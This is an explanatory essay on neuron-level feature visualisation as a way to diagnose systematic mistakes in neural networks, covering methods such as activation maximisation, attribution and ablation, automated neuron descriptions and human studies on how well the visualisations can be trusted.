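# Neuron-level visualisation as a way to explain systematic mistakes in neural networks

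## The proposal and what would count as a diagnosis

Neuron-level visualisation is a set of methods for finding what the individual computing elements of a trained neural network respond to, usually by making a picture. Researchers have used it mostly on networks that label photographs. Part of its appeal is that when a network keeps making the same kind of mistake, someone who can look at its parts may be able to diagnose why, and perhaps work out how training produced the fault. The idea's best-known advocate is Chris Olah, who has pursued it at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An early statement of the idea, from June 2015, was built around a picture of a dumbbell.

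### Networks and their errors

An image classifier takes in a photograph as numbers, the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and puts out one score for each label it can give (a thousand labels, in the network that Olah and his co-workers have studied most). Between input and output lie layers of neurons. A neuron here is a small calculation. It multiplies each output of the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative:

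activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the outputs of the earlier neurons, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. An image network applies the same neuron at every position in the picture, and researchers call this repeated neuron a channel.

The network's final scores are the logits. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. A label with logit z gets e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the labels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat the logits as the evidence for each label and the probabilities as how likely each label is, given that evidence. A label's probability can go up because its own logit rises or because the other labels' logits fall, and they found that lowering the other logits is often the easier way to raise it.

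*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, describes networks with 10 to 30 layers. Engineers train them on millions of examples, gradually adjusting the weights until the networks give the right labels. Neurons in the first layers respond to features such as edges and corners, those in the middle to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and those near the end to whole buildings or trees. Because the engineers specify only the right answers and not how to reach them, anyone who wants to know what a neuron responds to has to examine the trained network.

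Many of a classifier's errors are scattered and have nothing obvious in common. A systematic mistake recurs on a kind of input that one can describe. One common source is a spurious correlation, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. Olah and Ludwig Schubert, writing for OpenAI, give the example of a network that had to tell frying pans from woks. The network had sensibly learned that woks are rounder and deeper, but it also treated noodles as evidence for "wok", and adding noodles to the corner of an image produced the wrong label 45% of the time. Noodles would still be decent evidence for woks in test photographs from the same source as the training data, so a good test score would not expose the dependence and might partly rest on it. Systematic mistakes have other sources too. Olah and Schubert mention strange bugs that arise when a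 network uses the same internal detector for two different labels.

### The proposal

Mordvintsev and colleagues made their pictures by starting from random noise and gradually changing it to raise the network's output for a chosen label, say "banana". This worked badly until they also required the image to have some of the statistics of a natural photograph, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. The same procedure works for a single neuron or channel in the middle of a network, and is now usually called feature visualisation.

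Mordvintsev and colleagues meant the visualisations partly as a check on what the network had learned. Engineers hope that a network trained on forks will pick up what matters (a handle, a few tines) and ignore what does not (size, colour, which way the fork points), and a picture of the network's "fork" is one way to find out whether it has. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, and Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had not quite isolated what a dumbbell is. They guessed at the reason: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They added that visualisation "can help us correct these kinds of training mishaps."

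Olah has restated the idea several times since, with more emphasis on safety. In March 2019 researchers at Google and OpenAI published activation atlases, large maps of what many neurons in a network jointly represent. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) announced them for Google. In the companion post for OpenAI, Olah and Schubert wrote that a better understanding of how networks make decisions would let people "identify weaknesses and investigate failures". Later that year Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, summarised Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah had given him four ways such work could help, the most important being to catch problems by auditing a system before its release.

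In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah argued that testing a system is not enough, because it covers only the cases in the test data and those somebody thought of. A system can pass all of them while "doing the right thing" for the wrong reasons, by relying on something biased that nobody noticed. Even if full understanding of a network proves out of reach, he said, inspection might still catch some problems with some probability, and the developers would then get a second try.

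Olah most often compares understanding a neural network to reading a program. Olah and Schubert pointed out that engineers can review every path through a critical piece of software before putting it into use, but had no comparable way to check a neural network. In the interview, Olah likened neurons to a program's variables and weights to its instructions, which make sense only once a reader knows what the variables hold. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) adds that a programmer writes source code, which a compiler turns into the file that the machine runs, whereas training goes straight from a goal to finished weights without any source code. Olah suspected that recovering something like source code from any interesting network would be harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a very large operating system.

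Olah calls the picture a variable name, which is easier to use than the serial number "4c447" and suggests what the neuron does, but he told his audience that it is not decisive evidence. A program with well-named variables can still have a bug, and the names will not always help to find it.

### Five claims in one picture

It is easy to look at the arm on the dumbbell and feel that one has understood a fault, its cause and its cure. Those are separate claims, and they need separate evidence. In rising order of strength:

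1. This neuron responds to X. (The network's "dumbbell" output responds to arms.)
2. X contributes to the error. (Arms, or missing arms, lead the network to mislabel photographs.)
3. Knowing this predicts new errors. (One can say in advance which further photographs it will get wrong.)
4. Changing it repairs the error. (Remove the dependence on arms and those photographs come out right.)
5. The training history explains why the network learned it. (The training photographs showed dumbbells only in people's hands.)

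The 2015 picture does support the statement that the output responds to arms, but none of the others. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah argues that optimised images separate correlation from causation, since whatever is in the image is there because it made the neuron respond. The only other constraint in 2015 was that the image should have statistics like those of natural images, and a preference for smooth neighbouring pixels could not have produced a forearm by itself.

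Even so, the support is limited. Mordvintsev and colleagues do not specify whether they raised the logit or the probability. If it was the probability, the arm might appear because it lowers the score of a rival label. Olah also describes these images as a "super stimulus", the most extreme version of what a neuron responds to, so they do not show how much an ordinary arm in an ordinary photograph adds to the score. A picture of one stimulus also does not rule out others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and calls such neurons polysemantic. The paper gives seven lines of evidence that one family of neurons responds to curves, including real photographs, artificial test images and the weights themselves, but still allows that some rare second trigger might exist.

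The 2015 post cannot show that a neuron contributed to an error, because it reports no photograph of a dumbbell that the network missed and no photograph of something else that it labelled a dumbbell. A network could respond to arms and still label every bare dumbbell correctly if the dumbbell's shape was enough evidence. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that, in general, pictures of neurons help to show what a network detects, but not how it combines what it detects or why it reached a decision. To address those questions they use attribution, which estimates how much a neuron contributed to an output, but they concede that there was reason to think no existing attribution method was quite right. A more direct test is to paint the arm out of a mislabelled photograph, or switch the neuron off (an ablation), and see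 whether the error goes away. It would be worth running the same test on correctly labelled photographs, because arms are often a good clue to dumbbells and a neuron that responds to them may prevent more mistakes than it causes.

Prediction is a stricter test still, because the investigator has to commit before seeing the result. The dumbbell picture suggests that a dumbbell alone on a rack should score lower than one in a fist, and that an arm gripping a bottle should raise the "dumbbell" score. Nobody reported trying either in 2015. Predictions of this kind have been tested with noodles in photographs of frying pans and, in a better-known case, with a baseball and a shark. The noodles produced the wrong label 45% of the time, but they would explain little if a patch of lettuce in the same corner did so nearly as often. Visualisation is worth the effort when it suggests mistakes that neither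 the test data nor common sense would have suggested, and a person who looked through the training photographs of woks might have thought of noodles without examining any neurons.

Showing that a repair worked requires comparing error rates before and after it, on photographs that were not used to design it, and checking what else changed. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that such mistakes could be corrected but described no correction. Training on more pictures of dumbbells by themselves is the obvious remedy for the dumbbell error and might well work, but this would not show that the diagnosis was right, because extra data can fix a fault that nobody has located. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues warned in 2018 of a further risk when the picture guides the repair. If people train a network until it looks right in their interface, its appearance there may become misleading, and a picture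 that looks right would then be weak evidence that the repair had worked.

That leaves the training history, which the post offers only as a "maybe". Somebody could have checked this guess by counting the training images that showed a dumbbell without an arm, but a count alone would not have shown the cause. Even if the network had seen some bare dumbbells, arms that appeared in, say, four photographs out of five would still have been useful evidence during training, and the same picture could have resulted. To show that the photographs were the cause, one would have to change the proportion, train again and see whether the arm disappears. In 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggested, as future work, a finer tool that would trace a particular detector, such as one for floppy ears, to the training images that most caused it to respond.

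An investigator does not have to establish the five in order. An engineer can repair a fault without knowing which neurons took part in it, and can know the training history without being able to predict any new mistakes. But anyone who claims to have explained a systematic mistake by looking at a neuron is claiming at least that the neuron responds to X and that X contributes to the error, and usually hints at the rest.

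### Familiar shapes

Everything above assumes that people interpret the pictures correctly, and there was early doubt about that. Mordvintsev and colleagues' network turned vague shapes in photographs of clouds into animals, which they compared to children seeing shapes in clouds. A person inspecting the network's pictures can likewise see things that aren't there. Olah's slides on image networks, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, devote a page to the question "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?"

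The slides contain a good example of how this could happen. Neuron 4b:409 responds to photographs of dogs' heads. It might detect the heads themselves, snouts within a wide area of the image, or a fur texture that happens to occur only on heads. Olah considered the question settled by an optimised image that showed a snout, eyes and fur in roughly their proper arrangement. This uses one kind of picture to interpret another, and later experiments have measured how far such optimised images can be trusted.

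Choosing the wrong reading would send an investigator looking for the wrong errors, because a neuron that responds to fur texture, unlike one that responds to the arrangement of a head, should misfire on a coat or a rug. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues thought that much of the disagreement in the field came from this ambiguity. Sceptics held that earlier researchers had misread neurons that seemed meaningful, and people on both sides lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that merely accompanies the object. A label can also be too coarse. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues noted that GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the image network behind most of this work, has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. The phrase "floppy ear" does not distinguish them.

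Olah's answer to his own question was to edit the network. If researchers understand a circuit, meaning a group of neurons and the connections between them, they should be able to predict what a change to its weights will do. He reports removing a detector for heads and necks that face right, after which the network mislabelled animals facing right. He also reports that a small Python program, based on the team's understanding of the network, filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers and produced working curve detectors. Both results are much better evidence than a picture. But both concern parts of the network that the team already understood well, and the removal caused a new mistake, whereas a diagnosis would have to explain an existing one. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well. Coverage was best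 in the early layers, where neurons respond to lines and curves and not yet to anything resembling a dumbbell.

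## How to show what a neuron responds to and what it does to the output

Feature visualisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly to it. Attribution and ablation then test whether the neuron contributed to a mistake, though in some simple cases both wrongly suggest that it did not.

### Making the picture

A program starts with an image x made of random noise and runs it through the network to get the neuron's activation, f(x). It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry for every red, green and blue value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the activation would rise if that one value rose slightly. (Training relies on the same calculation, applied to the weights instead of the pixels.) The program moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

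x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here η sets the size of the step. The program runs the altered image through the network, computes a new gradient and repeats. The goal is x* = argmax f(x), the image with the highest activation of all possible images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the procedure can only be expected to find a local maximum, an image whose activation no small change would increase.

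The user can choose f to measure a neuron at one position, a whole channel or the logit of a label. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* (2017) for whole channels. For labels, they got better-looking images by raising the logit than by raising the probability.

If the program does only this, the picture is usually useless because it fills with noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the neuron responds very strongly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used the plain procedure to raise the probability of a label and quickly produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled with over 99.99% confidence.

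Part of the reason is that the program can adjust about 150,000 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The network learned only from photographs, which are a tiny fraction of the images those values could make. Nothing in the formula keeps the search near photographs, and thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large activation. Olah and his co-authors said they did not fully understand the patterns, but they attributed much of the effect to the way image networks shrink a picture between layers, by skipping positions or combining neighbouring ones. When the gradient travels back through those layers, it affects some pixels more strongly than others in a checkerboard pattern, which then appears in the image.

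One remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) for images that look unnatural:

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* (2025) still uses it, together with a penalty on large pixel values. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Total variation and blurring are both frequency penalties, which suppress patterns that change quickly from pixel to pixel, including genuine edges. A neuron that responds to fine detail may therefore get a misleadingly soft picture.

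Jitter shifts the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step. A noise pattern often has its effect only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid, whereas a snout is still recognisable after moving three pixels to the left. Over many steps, the patterns that survive are the ones that keep the activation high wherever they land. The full recipe in *Feature Visualization* ran for 2,560 steps. Each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The recipe also adjusted the strength of coarse and fine waves across the image instead of individual pixels, which gave much better pictures. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether adjusting waves only sped up the search or also changed where it ended.

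A learned image prior is a much stronger constraint. Researchers train a second network to generate realistic photographs, and the program then searches only among the images that this generator can make. The results are the most lifelike, but it is hard to know which parts of a picture come from the neuron and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on photographs of dumbbells in people's hands might well add an arm whether or not the classifier depended on arms. Pictures made under weak constraints are therefore better evidence for diagnosing mistakes, even though they are harder to make out.

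Researchers are still working on this trade-off. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), earlier methods gave few interpretable pictures for networks newer than VGG, a design from 2014. It presents MACO, a method that also marks where in an image the neuron's trigger lies. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the picture with statistics from real images, because older methods often produced artefacts or repeated the same motif. The resulting pictures are easier to understand, but what appears in them may again come from the real images.

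### Real photographs and second meanings

A simpler way to study a neuron is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate it most. These dataset examples cannot contain anything unnatural, and those further down the list show what activates the neuron moderately. Their weakness is that things such as heads and fur occur together in photographs, so the examples may not show which of them the neuron responds to.

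Optimised images and photographs work best together, as a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 illustrates. A single optimised image showed two eyes and some downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs in *Feature Visualization* were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon similar in colour and texture to a dog's coat. The spoon is the most useful picture for finding mistakes, because it shows the neuron responding strongly with no dog present.

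In that case several images led to one better description, but sometimes no single description fits. Neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic and responds to both cats and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argue that it is not detecting a shape the two share, because the optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element.

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a single generated image can easily miss the cars. The program starts from noise and repeatedly changes the image to increase the neuron's activation. If the noise looks slightly more like whiskers than like a radiator grille, every step makes the whiskers clearer, and the final image shows only a cat. Ranking photographs by how strongly they activate the neuron can also hide its response to cars, if cats fill the top twenty places and the first car is in thirty-fifth.

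Optimising several different images at once did reveal the cars, along with cats and foxes. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had started from averages of real images instead of noise, so that different starting points would lead to different kinds of trigger. Pushing the images to differ can introduce irrelevant objects, and starting from a set of photographs won't reveal a trigger that is missing from the set.

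If a network labels a van as a cat and tests suggest that neuron 4e:55 is responsible, someone who had seen only the neuron's cat picture would probably look for something cat-like in the van. But the neuron also responds to the fronts of vehicles in general. Switching it off might correct the label but also remove some of the network's evidence for cars. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspect that such neurons arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons, which they call superposition.

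### Groups of neurons

Since several neurons usually respond together, it can make more sense to visualise a combination of them by maximising a weighted sum of their activations. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, they got a black and white mosaic. They also tried random combinations, which often seemed meaningful, but less often than single neurons did.

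*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a more systematic way to choose the combinations, non-negative matrix factorisation. For one photograph, the activations of a layer form a table A with a row for each position in the image and a column for each channel. The method looks for two much smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ S × C

C gives the share of each channel in each group, and S gives the strength of each group at each position. The program chooses the entries of C and S to minimise the squared difference between A and S × C, and no entry may be negative. This condition suits neurons whose activations cannot fall below zero, and it means that groups can add to one another but not cancel out. Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors acknowledge that the condition makes the summary less efficient, but in their experience the groups were more independent and easier to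 interpret. They then made an optimised picture for each group, so that a viewer could look at a handful of pictures instead of tens of thousands of activations.

They warn that the groups fit only the photograph they came from, so every new image needs new ones. This makes the groups hard to use for explaining a systematic mistake, because an investigator wants to know what forty mislabelled photographs have in common. The investigator also has to choose whether to factorise activations or attributions. Factorising the activations summarises what the layer detected, but a large group may have had no influence on the label. Summarising what produced the label requires factorising attributions.

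Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied a variant to language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. The variant allows negative numbers in one of the two small tables because a language model's neurons can have negative activations. The researchers found that the same combinations of neurons recur across features with related meanings.

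### Descriptions in words

Gradient ascent needs an input that can change by small amounts, but text changes by a whole word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Research on language models has therefore relied heavily on dataset examples, which another language model summarises. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation Transluce, refined the method and described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

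For each neuron, they searched about a million chats and ten billion tokens of web text for the excerpts with the highest activations and, separately, those with the most negative ones. An explainer model then generated 25 descriptions, each from 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the most activating tokens marked. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token in some new excerpts. Each description was scored by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the highest-scoring description went into the database.

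The scoring can show that a plausible explanation is wrong. One neuron in the model's last layer responded to passages in English, Russian and Italian about share documents, software bugs and black holes. The explainer's proposal of "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. Another proposal, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The neuron responded to a few letters, regardless of the passage's subject.

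On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert who worked from the same excerpts and could use the score to revise. The simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with one that had not. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's, so the scores evidently depend a lot on the simulator. Describing about half a million neurons automatically cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. At the expert's pace of 3.6 minutes per neuron, people would need roughly 27,000 hours to do the same.

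Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in activation, and 20 of the 25 excerpts used to choose each description came from the top of the neuron's range. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with high attributions sometimes had activations well below that range, where the description might not apply. They also found neurons labelled "bible" that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. An investigator who starts from a mistake is quite likely to encounter activations below the top of the range, because a neuron that fires on the wrong input may not fire at full strength.

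Other groups have tried to base explanations on more kinds of evidence. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, experimented with prompts that also ask the explainer to consider which next tokens a neuron makes more likely, so that the description covers some of the neuron's effect as well as its triggers. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, a system for image networks from a project led by Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann. MAIA has a language model generate or edit images, check the neuron's activation on them and design the next test from the result. In principle, it can test a neuron on a spoon with a dog's fur even if no such image exists in the dataset.

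### From response to output

To estimate how much a neuron contributed to an output, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation:

attribution = a × ∂z/∂a

Here a is the activation and z is usually a logit. If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3 and each extra unit of activation adds 0.5 to the "Labrador retriever" logit, its attribution is 1.5. To study a mistake, one can let z be the logit of the wrong label minus the logit of the right one, so that a positive attribution means the neuron pushes the network towards the error.

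The direct check is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero, running the rest of the network again and measuring how far z falls. As *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains for inputs, value times gradient is a first-order estimate of the change in output from setting the value to zero. It assumes that the slope stays constant between the current value and zero. When it does, attribution and ablation agree exactly. Attribution takes much less computation, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons, while ablation needs a new run for each.

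The slope often changes between the current input and zero. Take an ordinary neuron with the output max(0, x − 10) and an input of 10.1. Its output is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so multiplying slope by input gives x an attribution of 10.1, about a hundred times the output. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.1, which is the right answer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives this example with slightly different numbers. An investigator who ranks neurons by attribution should therefore confirm at least the top of the list by ablation.

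Ablation can mislead too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that when someone alters an image to test which pixels mattered, the score may drop just because the network has never seen anything like the altered image. The same could happen inside a network if zero is an unusual value for a neuron that is nearly always active. A sensible second test is to set the neuron to its average activation instead of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether the network or the attribution method was misbehaving, which is a serious problem when the network is being studied because it makes mistakes.

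### Two neurons with the same job

There is a small case in which attribution and single ablations agree and are both misleading. Let two neurons have activations a and b, and let

output = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. The sum is 2 and the output is 1. Raising a slightly, to 1.01, leaves the output at 1, so the slope is zero and the attribution of a is 1 × 0 = 0. The same goes for b. Ablation gives:

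| Neurons left on | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing neurons one at a time can miss what they do together. In one network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to show this failure, the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons. Computing it takes only one ordinary neuron and a subtraction. When a and b are both 1, removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they account for the whole output.

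Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, avoids the zeros by averaging the slope along the route from a baseline to the actual values. In this example, both neurons start at zero and rise together. The output rises until each neuron reaches ½ and their sum is 1, then stays flat. The slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so each neuron's share is ½, and the two shares add up to the full change in output.

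This split reflects more fairly which neurons contributed, but the ½ does not predict the effect of ablation, since switching off one neuron still leaves the output unchanged. The way credit is divided is also partly a convention. For an output of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, whereas averaging over the possible orders of switching the inputs on gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

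The opposite error occurs when an output needs both neurons. If the output is max(0, a + b − 1) and a = b = 1, removing either neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each neuron gets an attribution of 1, so the pair seems to have contributed 2 to an output of 1.

Redundant neurons can hide each other's effects. If one of InceptionV1's floppy-ear detectors is turned off, the others might keep the "Labrador retriever" score about where it was. Attribution to the final probabilities can also hide a neuron's effect, because the slope of a label's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The attribution can therefore be close to zero for every neuron when the network is most confident of a wrong label, which is a good reason to use logits instead. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that interactions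 between neurons can distort attribution, but describes the problem as small between neighbouring layers, where the relation is nearly linear. It also reports from experience that attribution from high-level neurons to the output was more consistent than attribution to pixels.

So a zero attribution or an ablation without effect does not rule a neuron out. Switching off neurons in groups can help, but 10,000 neurons make about 50 million pairs and far more groups of three or four. Even when pictures and descriptions prove little by themselves, they are useful here because they suggest which neurons might be doing the same job. If five neurons all seem to respond to noodles, one can switch off all five and see whether the network then labels the frying pan correctly. Painting the noodles out of the image is simpler and removes the trigger for every noodle neuron, including any that nobody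 has found, but it does not show which neurons contributed to the error.

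## How far the pictures can be trusted

A picture of a neuron helps with a diagnosis only if the person looking at it learns something true about the neuron. From 2020 on, researchers mostly based in Tübingen tested this by showing people such pictures and asking them to predict how neurons would respond to photographs. People learned something from optimised images, but they usually learned at least as much from real photographs. Their predictions became much worse when the test photographs produced slightly less extreme responses in the neurons.

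### Guessing which photograph a neuron prefers

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues used the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to make optimised images for channels in InceptionV1. Each participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Beside them were nine reference images that activated the same channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The references were optimised images in some trials and photographs in others. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

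Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the optimised images did carry information. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to do better. With photographs, people also answered almost four seconds faster and were more often very confident. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw a single reference image instead of eighteen, they scored about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

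Inexperience does not seem to explain the result, since people familiar with image networks did no better than lay people. Nor does an unlucky choice of neurons. Channels picked for being easy to interpret gave slightly better scores than random ones, but the difference was not significant. (With so few participants, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.)

One could object that using photographs as test images gave photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks behave on natural images. That is a good answer for systematic mistakes, because most of the mistakes that matter happen on photographs.

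Another reason the task is easy, however, is that participants don't need to know exactly what the neuron responds to. Someone who has seen nine dogs and must choose between a dog and a bridge will choose the dog, whether the neuron responds to heads, snouts or fur. A score of 92% therefore doesn't show that people can tell from photographs which of these it is. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image for the harder channels, and couldn't explain how they had done it. An investigator needs an idea they can put into words and test, and people can evidently match images without having one.

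### Covering part of the photograph

Olah argued that optimised images separate causes from mere correlations. If they do, someone who has seen them should be better at predicting how a neuron's activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square over part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more strongly, so chance was again 50%.

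People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because people can guess that a dog's head matters more than the sky behind it. Optimised images raised this to about 67%. Photographs worked equally well, as did photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible, which requires no knowledge of the neuron, scored 63%. The two researchers who designed the task did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

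One group saw five photographs together with four optimised images and did no better than the others. Using both kinds had helped Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert see that one neuron responded to fur, but it gave no measurable advantage over many neurons in this task.

Each square measured 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of a 224 by 224 image, which is too large to remove a snout and leave the fur around it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the finest distinctions that optimised images are supposed to reveal. Results also varied a lot between neurons. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored clearly below chance on another. This variation matters because someone investigating a mistake has to interpret whichever neurons contributed to it, and cannot choose a clear one as a researcher writing about a neuron can.

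### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

There was some reason to hope that networks built after InceptionV1 (2014) would be easier to read, since a larger network has more neurons and might not need to make one neuron stand for several things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-photograph task on 767 neurons from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million.

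None of the other networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People scored about 80% for every network when they had photographs as references, and did worse with optimised images wherever the researchers compared the two. Optimised images were clearly more helpful for a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input than for its ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful for both.

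The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. Earlier test photographs had the very highest and lowest activations, but now the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile. In a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate the neuron more strongly, so it was still an unusually strong example. Yet accuracy fell close to chance for people shown optimised images. It also dropped sharply for people shown photographs instead, and some neurons that had been easy to predict no longer were. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also checked whether the strongest photographs formed a separate group, which would have made the harder task unfair, but found that the activations tapered off smoothly.

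This matters more for diagnosis than whether optimised images or photographs work better. A neuron that contributes to a mistake may be only moderately active, and in that range the participants could hardly predict anything from the optimised images. An investigator who spends a day on one neuron and runs tests would presumably do better than a crowd worker who sees each neuron once, but partly because of the tests.

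### How the network processes a picture

Optimised images might help so little because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, investigated this with the label outputs of InceptionV1, because it is known what each one represents. They ran the optimised image for a label through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs with the same label. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the same neurons respond most strongly to both images. They rescaled it so that 1 meant the usual agreement between two photographs with the same label and 0 the usual agreement between photographs with different labels.

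Agreement was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for the optimised cat differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for a pizza photograph would. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted low agreement in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but it extended to layers that respond to parts of objects. They concluded that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

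This is strong evidence against concluding from the eyes in the "cat" picture that the network relies on the same eye detectors when it labels a photograph of a cat. It is weaker evidence against the simpler claim that the output responds to eyes. A line drawing of a cat would probably correlate poorly with photographs in many layers too, but it can still show what a cat looks like. The correlation also counts every neuron in a layer, including neurons that respond to the sofa behind the cat and may have no effect on the label.

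Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading pictures while barely changing how it labels photographs.

### What the highest activation leaves open

The same researchers asked mathematically when a visualisation is guaranteed to let a user predict a neuron's behaviour. In their set-up, an image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the neuron's activation f(x) also lies between 0 and 1. The user sees the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max, and must then predict f(x) for other images.

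Someone who ignores both images and always guesses the midpoint between f_min and f_max will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no way of using the images can guarantee anything better. For any neuron f and any method of prediction, there is another neuron f′ with exactly the same visualisation for which the method's largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2

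This remains true if the user knows that f belongs to a neural network, or even that the network was trained in the ordinary way to reduce its errors. The same holds if f consists of straight-line pieces, or if it never falls when an input rises. A second theorem shows that in all these cases the user cannot even be sure of telling whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

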